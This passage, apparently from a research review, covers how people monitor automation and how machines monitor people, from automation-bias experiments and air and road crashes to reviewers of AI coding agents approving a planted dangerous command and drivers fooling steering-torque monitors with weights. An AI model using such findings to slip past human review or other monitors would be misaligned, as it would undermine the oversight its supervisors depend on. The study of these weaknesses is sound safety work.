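| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students working without the aid responded to 97% of these events, so the events were easy to see, but students with the aid missed 41% of them. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

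The students underestimated the aid, so excessive faith in it is not a good explanation. They put its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94% both for giving notice of events and for giving correct instructions. They knew that it made mistakes and still did not check it against gauges on the same screen. Warning people that a system is imperfect may therefore do little to change how they supervise it.

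The aid still helped overall. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. But this comparison counts every error equally. If an error on one of the 12 did twice as much harm as an ordinary error, the students without the aid would have done slightly better overall. In flying, the difference in harm can be far greater.

The experiment shows that an aid can make people miss what they would otherwise see, but its participants were students, so its percentages should not be applied to airline crews.

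### Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload in routine operation. But if people lose track of a system as the machine takes over more of the work, it should also make performance worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on more stages of a task or does more within a stage.

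The group tested this trade-off in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) and with worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34). The takeover figure comes from only nine experiments, three of which found no effect. Because the method used rankings, it cannot show how large the harm was.

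Performance after a breakdown suffered most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. A system that shows a pilot where the traffic is leaves the pilot to decide where to turn. Once the system also picks the turn, the pilot can stop thinking about the traffic. The correlation between this change and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That is a plausible warning to designers, but the figure seems to rest on just two experiments, which is too little evidence for a rule.

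Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that the result would carry over to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) subtitled their talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment". They then tested the prediction on expert operators in a full-scale simulator and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Crews tested a plant's pressure-relief equipment using a computerised procedure system that had four versions, from manual to highly automated. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and one measure of their awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the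 lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the valve had failed while the procedure system kept working, and a working procedure system might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have needed the procedure system itself to stop or give bad guidance. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experimenters had measured awareness by asking operators which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were. The experimenters had not measured routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition they could have missed a real difference. In their own ratings, the operators did report more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased.

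The objection about the valve is enough to keep the study from refuting the model, but not to show that the model holds in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning also object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not predict what happens in complex ones. A direct test would compare trained crews using several degrees of automation that fails without warning. It would need far more crews than most simulator researchers can recruit.

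### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 stalled on approach to Amsterdam and crashed in a field short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer, who was flying, was still in training on the route. The captain was instructing, and a third pilot sat behind them as an observer.

The Dutch Safety Board traced the accident to a faulty radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground. The left altimeter read −8 feet while the aircraft was still far above the ground. The autothrottle used that reading and went into the mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept following the correct path to the runway. With the engines idling, the autopilot could hold that path only by raising the nose, and the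 aircraft slowed.

At first nothing looked wrong, because the crew expected to see idle thrust. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway while it was above the normal descent path, so they needed to lose both height and speed. The fault became visible only when the speed fell through the target of 144 knots and kept falling, and by then the crew were busy with a late landing checklist.

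The displays showed the problem. A label read "RETARD", the name of the landing mode, but it looked much like a normal indication for an aircraft meant to be slowing. At 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and flashed. None of the pilots reacted until a mechanical warning shook the control column at 460 feet. The first officer then pushed the throttles forward, but let go when the captain took over. The autothrottle was still on and closed the throttles again. By the time the captain applied full power, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled too low to recover.

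The crew could not easily have worked out the cause. They had seen signs of an altimeter fault, but their manuals did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter alone. They could still have seen that the aircraft was too slow, and the airline's rules required them to abandon the approach if it was not stable at 1,000 feet. The first officer's training, the checklist and the rushed approach competed for their attention, like the extra tasks in the 1993 experiment. As Bainbridge had described, the automation held the path so well that the loss of speed was the main outward sign of trouble.

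The flight recorder showed similar altimeter faults on two of the aircraft's previous eight flights, both of which landed safely, so people can catch this failure. On the accident flight, the fault occurred during an approach in which idle thrust looked right for longer than usual.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles an hour, with an employee behind the wheel to intervene if necessary.

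The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. It classified Herzberg at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving into the car's path.

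About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software identified an imminent collision. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to act during the pause, but the car gave no warning until the pause had ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less time than a person needs to move a foot to the brake.

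Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo's later simulations suggested that the emergency braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but seldom checked the recordings.

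The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down. The Safety Board named this inattention as the immediate cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

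Both judgements can be right. The operator ignored a basic duty, but Uber had removed or delayed the other defences and then gave one person the dull job of watching a car that usually drove well, on a route the operator had covered dozens of times. In the model, each of those decisions made safety depend more on c, and none of them raised it. A warning when the sensors first detected an object in the road would at least have helped the operator to look up, although frequent false warnings might have taught operators to ignore it.

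Evidence on ordinary drivers using partial automation is less consistent than evidence on operators who were paid to watch, such as Uber's. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, while others found that mental workload was about the same as in manual driving.

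### People supervising software agents

A very large number of programmers now supervise coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. People check an agent's work either step by step or when it has finished. These systems record what their supervisors do, so some parts of monitoring are easier to measure than in a cockpit.

People can check an agent's work by reviewing its finished changes before they go into a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' changes to open-source software, carried out during 2025 by 400 people who each did several. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79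 in the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, with reviewers looking less carefully as approving became a habit. They did not measure whether the agents' code had improved, and all four main agents were updated during the period. They argue that reviewers responding to better code would have kept inspecting it just as closely. But better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, so fewer comments are weak evidence of less inspection. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs of habituation in both reviewers' behaviour and their writing. It found a change in behaviour but not the expected decline in the language of the reviews.

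Other users supervise an agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, the AI company's own coding agent, which by default asked for permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

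Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is possible, but part of the increase is automatic, because users who have turned off permission requests can object only by interrupting. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, but also because the agent was slow. The figures show that experienced users were still involved, but not what share of serious mistakes they caught.

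Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code on a coding task. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

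This is one of the few direct measurements of c for people supervising a working AI system, and it is very low. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so the company had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving a bad command. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study was measuring. Real users may do better than 13.6%, though the fall during a session resembles what Mackworth found with the dial.

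In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they checked, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a perfect supervisor would have approved nearly all of them too. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for a different approach rather than the discovery of an error. Even so, people have more reason to think about a plan than about the fiftieth request to run a routine command.

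## Machines as monitors of people

Because people are poor at watching reliable machines, designers have built machines that watch people. A camera can check whether a driver is looking at the road, and a cockpit computer can detect that a pilot hasn't touched the controls for some time. Such a monitor can raise c by alerting a supervisor whose attention has drifted from the machine. It can also call for help if the person can no longer do the job. But it also adds to q, because it may misjudge a healthy pilot and interrupt them when they are flying well.

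### From sensor to intervention

In a typical drowsiness monitor for cars, an infrared camera films the driver's face. Software uses the images to estimate how sleepy the driver is, often from the percentage of time that the eyelids are nearly closed. If the estimate is above a threshold that engineers have chosen, the car sounds a chime or shakes the seat. If the driver still doesn't react, some cars slow down and stop.

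Much of the trouble comes from estimating a driver's fitness to drive, which no sensor measures. A camera measures the eyelids, which may droop because the driver is sleepy, because the sun is low or because that driver's eyelids always droop. The system can therefore misjudge the driver even when the sensor is accurate.

Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but delays warnings. In *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, written for EASA, Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) reviewed the available sensors and concluded that a pilot has to be asleep or dead for several minutes before software set to avoid false alarms can reliably report it.

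### What each kind of monitor misses

Roelen and colleagues compared most of the methods in the table below and found none that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Measuring steering torque, the twisting force on the wheel, is a method for cars.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses or misreads |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on the face | Closed eyes, a head turned away | A person who faces forward but is thinking about something else; a face in poor light |
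| Eye tracking | Direction of gaze, blinking, pupil size | Whether the person took in what they looked at; eyes behind sunglasses |
| Heart signals | A stopped heart, changes in stress | Confusion with a normal pulse; movement and talking can disturb the signal |
| Brain signals | Sleep, drowsiness, mental workload | Readings suffer from electrical interference, and the person must wear electrodes |
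| Steering torque | A hand moving the wheel | Where the driver is looking; a weight can imitate a hand |
| Dead-man device | Failure to press a switch or pedal | A person who presses it out of habit |
| Checks on control inputs | Illogical commands, or none for a long time | Incapacitation while the job requires no input |

Railways have long used dead-man devices, which require the driver to operate a switch or pedal regularly. If the driver stops, the train warns the driver and then brakes. Drivers can learn to operate the device without thinking. In the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, the driver was incapacitated but the pedal stayed down, so the train did not brake.

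Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor, fitted to some airliners, measures the time since a pilot last used certain switches or the radio, and displays "PILOT RESPONSE" if too much time passes. Airbus worked on a similar system in the early 2000s, but a study of 28 pilots on 28 flights showed that control inputs alone were not enough to judge fatigue. In cruise, a healthy pilot may have no reason to press anything for a long time. Software that looks for illogical commands also relies on pilot inputs, so it can miss an unconscious pilot, who gives no commands.

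Sensors on the body measure the person more directly, but they are uncomfortable and many are unreliable outside a clinic. Doctors call watches that misread movement or electrical interference as heart trouble "Smartwatch monsters". Combining methods helps when they fail in different circumstances. For example, sunglasses can stop an eye tracker from working but don't affect a dead-man switch. Two cameras are a weaker combination because the same glare may blind both.

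### The other pilot as a monitor

In an airliner, the standard for judging a machine that monitors a pilot is the other pilot. Incapacitation can be subtle. A pilot who is short of oxygen or badly fatigued may still sit upright and answer questions while making poor decisions. The other pilot can notice sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd remark, and can ask about it.

In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen (2025) argue in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that an automatic detector should be about as fast as that average. This is a weak basis for a standard, because it comes from one old experiment in which some pilots took much longer than the average. The standard also suits only cruising flight. In *Report on the preliminary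 safety risk identification for SiPOs*, which deals with flights that have only one pilot on board, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) conclude that detection must be almost instantaneous during take-off and landing.

In American accident data from the 1980s, charter and similar flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The data probably exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a lone pilot who faints and recovers may never appear in them, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

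A second pilot is little help when the same cause disables both pilots, as lack of oxygen did on a Helios Airways flight in 2005. Lack of oxygen would not disable an automatic monitor, so one could add protection even with two pilots on duty.

### False alarms when incapacitation is rare

Sudden and complete incapacitation is so rare that most alarms from even a very good detector would be false. Roelen and colleagues estimated its hourly rate from death and hospital-admission rates in the general population. For pilots aged 55 to 64, their estimates range from about one case in 17 million hours to about one in a million.

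Suppose that a detector never misses a case and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. That sounds excellent, since the pilots whom Roelen and colleagues surveyed had flown about 9,300 hours on average in their whole careers. Over a million hours, though, the detector will give 100 false alarms and, on the upper estimate, one real one. The chance that any particular alarm is real is:

1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

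On the lower estimate, there would be more than 1,600 false alarms for each real case.

These odds limit what the aircraft should do automatically. If the alarm only requires the pilot to press a button, 100 false alarms result in 100 unnecessary button presses. If it wakes a sleeping colleague, 100 rests are interrupted. If it starts an emergency automatic landing, 100 aircraft divert needlessly for each one that had to, and every unplanned landing carries some risk.

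A sensible design therefore starts with the least disruptive response and escalates only if the pilot does not answer. Suppose that a healthy pilot fails to answer a prompt within a minute one time in 100, and that the cause of the false alarm does not make this more likely. Only one of the 100 false alarms then reaches the next stage, where about half the alarms will be real. Waiting a minute is acceptable in cruise with the autopilot working, but it uses up most of the 90 seconds that a fellow pilot would need. A confused pilot who can still press the button will also pass the test.

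More of a detector's alarms will be real if it detects a more common condition. Roelen and colleagues analysed 6,300 responses to an online survey that asked European pilots how often they had taken control because a colleague was incapacitated. On average, the pilots reported doing so about once in 10,000 hours for total incapacitation and once in 1,700 for subtle incapacitation. At the rate for total incapacitation, the imagined detector would raise one false alarm for each real case, not 100. The survey rates may be too high, because the pilots volunteered and relied on memory. The rates also include problems other than medical collapse. Pilots mentioned fatigue most often, and many had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. A drowsiness detector would therefore have many more real cases to detect than a heart attack detector.

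The difference also matters for certification. Roelen and colleagues would treat a failure to detect incapacitation as a "major" failure, which may occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. If that limit applies to undetected cases, a detector of sudden collapse could meet it without detecting anything, because collapse is already rarer than that. But surveyed pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about once in 435 hours, so a detector would have to catch more than 99.5% of those cases to meet the same limit. A useful standard would have to state, for each kind of incapacitation, what share of cases the detector must catch and how quickly.

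### The EASA study of one pilot flying while the other sleeps

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. EASA commissioned an EU-funded study of whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. Researchers at the Dutch and German aerospace centres did most of the work, and the final report appeared in June 2025.

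Airline pilots already nap in their seats under a procedure called controlled rest. Hilditch (2020) found that pilots at one long-haul airline did so on 46% of the 239 flights studied. European guidance limits such a nap to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery. Under the new proposal, the resting pilot would be off duty for much longer, possibly outside the cockpit. The study's simulator experiments assumed a maximum of 150 minutes, including time to wake up, recover and hear a briefing.

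*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a test of five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. From 6:30 the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other seat. Two crews completed the full 150-minute rest period. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The two uninterrupted crews faced the same fire about 40 minutes after the rest period ended.

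The newly woken crews were about as fast as the uninterrupted crews in the urgent steps. On average they pushed the engine's fire button after 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0. They took much longer to clear the fire warning, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, but this step was not urgent, and one very slow crew accounted for most of the difference.

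One of the three woken first officers felt unfit to act. His captain carried out the procedure successfully alone, but with more effort. The aircraft effectively had only one working pilot during an engine fire, which average reaction times do not show.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Both captains who flew the full period reported strong boredom. One pilot suggested that in an emergency the tired captain might be a bigger problem than the colleague who had just woken. The captains also lost some of their usual ways of staying alert, because they moved about less and made fewer calls to avoid waking the first officer.

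This is too little evidence to settle the matter. Fischer and colleagues planned for ten crews to fly both versions, but in ten months they recruited only five, and each flew one version. No crew flew the same route with both pilots on duty throughout, so the fatigue may have come from the early start rather than from being alone. The experimenters also banned coffee and food, which pilots normally use to stay awake. On the other hand, the woken pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had been in light sleep, and waking from deep sleep at night would probably have impaired them more. Speed is also less sensitive than accuracy to the grogginess that follows sleep.

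Earlier research found that this grogginess, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the survey estimated that their own lasted 17 minutes on average. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a second experiment, run in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024, in which the returning pilot was not allowed to take action or join decisions for 15 minutes. The first officer flew during the captain's simulated rest, which the captain spent awake in a briefing room or at a coffee bar until the first officer called. The crews handled a passenger's worsening illness on one simulated flight and the loss of two hydraulic systems on another.

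Zon and Roelen report that most participants found the 15-minute rule hard to follow and thought it unrealistic for a captain to sit through an emergency without taking part. First officers who called the captain back early in the medical case had a lower workload than those who waited. One first officer, alone at the controls, chose the wrong airport for a diversion. A monitor that checked only whether the first officer was awake would have missed this error, which the pilots found only after the captain returned and they went through the decision together.

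Crews in the A320 experiment also said that it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. One pilot had just woken and had not followed the flight for more than an hour, and the other had to explain the situation while dealing with it. The experimenters had given them no special procedure for this briefing, so training might make it easier.

Having one pilot fly while the other sleeps also creates some practical problems that have little to do with alertness. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask before becoming unable to act usefully. The pilot flying alone cannot leave the seat to use the toilet, although healthy pilots go a little over every two hours on average.

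Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", mainly because of problems with detecting incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia. Manufacturers told them that the new aircraft would monitor their pilots but gave no details of the systems, so the researchers could not assess how well they would work. The study did not show that such flights are dangerous, but those who want the change have to prove that it is equally safe, and they had not done so.

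### Manufacturers and pilots' unions

The manufacturers argue that automation already lets one pilot handle long stretches of cruise, and that further systems can make up for the missing second pilot. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus listed aims that included managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload and allowing a safe toilet break. Zon and Roelen, however, expect no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer, and they found no sign of plans for that.

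In *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2021), the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, rejected flying with only one pilot on duty in any phase of an airline flight. It argued that isolation makes pilots more tired, and that a colleague woken from sleep may need up to 20 minutes to recover. It also asked why manufacturers do not put the new technology into two-pilot cockpits if it improves safety.

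On safety alone, that is a strong argument, because a good monitor plus two alert pilots should be safer than the same monitor plus one. It does not prove that one pilot with the monitor would be less safe than two pilots without it, which is the comparison EASA set out to make. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, since unions protect pilots' jobs and manufacturers sell aircraft.

EASA now plans to develop and test such systems in ordinary two-pilot operations first. These tests would provide the missing evidence, including the rate of false alarms, while a second pilot is still there to catch what the monitor misses.

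### Driver monitoring in cars

Many early systems for partly automated cars monitored the driver only by checking for torque on the steering wheel. In the crash that killed Joshua Brown in 2016, the Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that steering torque was a poor way to measure a driver's attention. Torque was also easy to fake. Sellers offered weights that fastened to the wheel, and in 2021 engineers at *Consumer Reports* used a weighted chain to get a Tesla to drive round a test track with nobody in the driver's seat.

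Drivers can also satisfy a monitor without cheating. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. After the first week, warnings escalated less often because the drivers had learned to respond in time, though a timely response does not show that a driver is watching the road.

Systems that permit hands-free driving cannot rely on steering-wheel torque, so they use a camera to check where the driver is looking. In early 2024, two cars using Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 miles an hour or more, to avoid false braking. At motorway speed the driver therefore had to notice the obstacle,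 but a camera can confirm only that the driver's eyes point the right way. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with driving under the influence, and a gaze camera may not detect that kind of impairment.

Independent tests have found most of these safeguards weak. In 2024 the Insurance Institute rated 14 partly automated systems on how well they kept drivers attentive and prevented misuse. It judged one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

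European rules now require some monitoring of drivers even in cars that the driver steers the whole time. Since July 2026, new cars in the European Union must warn distracted drivers, for example when a driver travelling at 50 kilometres an hour or more looks down for about three and a half seconds. In the United States, Congress ordered the safety regulator in 2021 to write a rule on technology that detects impaired drivers, but the regulator missed the November 2024 deadline.

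False alarms would be a serious problem for any American rule that let a car prevent someone from driving or stop itself during a trip. Americans spend very roughly 250 million hours a day at the wheel. A detector with one false alarm in 10,000 hours, the rate in the aircraft example, would stop about 25,000 fit drivers every day, and a car that stops on a motorway is itself a danger. A larger share of the alarms would be real than in aircraft, however, because impaired driving is much more common than a pilot's sudden collapse.

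### Privacy and acceptance

More revealing signals about a person's body or behaviour are often more intrusive to record. Zon and Roelen rule out electrodes for heart and brain signals because they expect pilots to refuse them. Roelen and colleagues add that European data-protection law and national rules on medical confidentiality may prevent any monitoring of pilots' vital signs with medical devices.

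Pilots also have a professional reason to object, because they can lose their licences on medical grounds. Roelen and colleagues believe that medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots hide them. If employers or licensing authorities could see a monitor's data, pilots would have a similar reason to hide problems from the monitor.

The subject was so sensitive that EASA asked the research project to stop updating its website, and the researchers stayed off social media and away from public conferences (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). Fischer and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity also made it harder to recruit pilots, so it may be one reason the evidence is weak.

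To protect drivers' privacy, European law requires drowsiness and distraction monitors in cars to process data inside the vehicle, delete it immediately afterwards and never make it available to third parties. This keeps the data from insurers and employers, but also makes it harder for outside researchers to learn how often the warnings are wrong.

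## When each monitor relies on the other

Pilots miss some of the automation's faults, and software that monitors pilots misses some of their lapses. Using both monitors should still help, because they should rarely miss the same problem. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, give the engineer's version of this argument. If one component fails 1 time in 10, two fail together 1 time in 100, and three 1 time in 1,000. This assumes that the components are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in the others more likely.

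### What two monitors miss together

The chance that monitors A and B both miss a fault is:

P(A misses it) × P(B misses it, given that A has missed it)

Two alert, independent monitors that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. Suppose instead that each relaxes because the other is there and misses 25%, and that either one misses 60% of the faults the other misses, perhaps because both watch the same display. Together they now miss 0.25 × 0.60, or 15%, which is more than the 10% that one alert monitor would miss alone. The table separates the effect of relaxing from the effect of missing the same faults. All the numbers are illustrative.

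| Arrangement | Faults each monitor misses | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert monitor | 10% | No second monitor | 10% |
| Two alert, independent monitors | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Two relaxed but independent monitors | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Two alert monitors that tend to miss the same faults | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Two relaxed monitors that tend to miss the same faults | 25% | 60% | 15% |

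In this example, the pair does worse than one alert monitor only when both members have become less careful and they also miss the same faults. Missing the same faults can make B useless, but it can't make the pair miss more than A does. For any pair to miss more than one alert monitor would, both members must have become less careful.

The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this possibility in a 2004 article on whether extra guards make nuclear sites safer. Cymek and colleagues report his calculation that if each added person made the others about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse. Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards might backfire: a single cause can defeat all of them, each may leave the work to the others, and the added protection may encourage people to take more risks. In *How a System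 Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of these three reasons.

### Experiments on people who share a monitoring task

In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) tested whether people check automation less when someone else is checking it too. They divided 46 people into three groups. One group monitored an automated process alone, and another believed that a partner was also monitoring it. The third had a partner but also expected feedback on their individual performance. People with a partner and no feedback checked the automation less than the other groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure.

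The 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues also measured what the two partners achieved together. Its 36 participants, nearly all students, worked at a screen that imitated a chemical plant's control room. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change a coolant, and checked an automated system's diagnoses. A full check required opening two readings, and participants had five seconds to start it before the next case came up. Half worked alone. The experimenters told the others that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. The partners could not see or talk to each other.

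People working alone fully checked an average of 112.3 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 84.6, about a quarter fewer. Together, the two partners covered an average of 125.0 diagnoses, counting each one that at least one of them checked. If both had checked as often as people working alone, and had skipped cases independently, they would have covered about 137. If they had skipped cases independently at their actual, lower rate of checking, they would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the real pairs did. The pairs therefore fell short of 137 because each partner made less effort, not because partners skipped the same cases.

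The pairs' advantage over single people, 125.0 against 112.3, was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues conclude that a second person may add little, but a study this small could easily miss a real benefit of that size. The trend over the 48 minutes is more worrying, because people working alone checked slightly more and people with a partner checked slightly less, so most of the pairs' early advantage disappeared.

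The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked the automation but not how well they detected failures. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured both in two further experiments. People with a partner found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pair together did better than one person.

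Psychologists use the term social loafing for this tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. A common explanation is that people make less effort when it seems unlikely to affect the result. If a partner will probably catch the fault anyway, and nobody will know who caught it, checking seems to achieve little. Individual feedback gives people a reason to check even when the partner is reliable.

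### Airline crews and automated aids

A follow-up to the student experiment on automation bias tested two-person crews. Skitka describes 48 pairs and 48 individuals who flew the same simple simulation with the same kind of imperfect aid. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Across both groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

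Students who were told about automation bias beforehand followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages made no difference.

Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, then studied professional crews in a cockpit setting. The crews still showed automation bias, and neither training nor prompts to verify had any effect. According to Skitka, the parallel study of pilots at NASA used only two-person crews and had no solo pilots for comparison. The study is good evidence that two professionals can both accept a machine's mistake, but weaker evidence that the second pilot adds nothing.

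### A robot as the partner

People may also relax when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Each image was blurred except for a small window that the student moved with a mouse, so the experimenters could record where each student searched. Half the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects.

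Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched about nine-tenths of each board, took about the same time and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot searched as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a monitor that tracked only where they looked would not have detected the problem.

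The result is fragile. It rests on five defects, and the reported test statistic (Z = −1.83) passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. The robot did not really inspect anything, and a partition hid it from the students while they worked. Loafing may also not be the cause. Students working alone had been finding defects throughout the session, whereas the robot's partners had gone three-quarters of it without finding one the robot had missed, so they may have stopped expecting any. The remedy depends on the cause, because individual feedback addresses loafing, while having the robot deliberately miss a few defects early on would do more to correct a false expectation.

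The robot and its partners did well together even when the partners were less attentive. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and its partners found enough others to bring the total to about 94, if nobody removed a correct mark. Students working alone found about 77. A second monitor who pays less attention can still be worth having when the first is very good.

### Evidence that both monitors share

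Two people who rely on the same evidence can fail together even if both work as hard as ever. Likewise, if a blocked sensor feeds both the autopilot and the pilot's speed display, the two will agree on the wrong speed. Their agreement looks like confirmation even though both depend on the same reading.

For example, suppose that 1 patient in 10 has a certain disease, which makes the odds 1 to 9, and that a shadow on an X-ray is four times as likely in patients who have it. After seeing the shadow, a doctor should put the odds at 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. An AI system then reports the same shadow, which adds no new evidence. A doctor who mistakenly treats the report as separate evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%.

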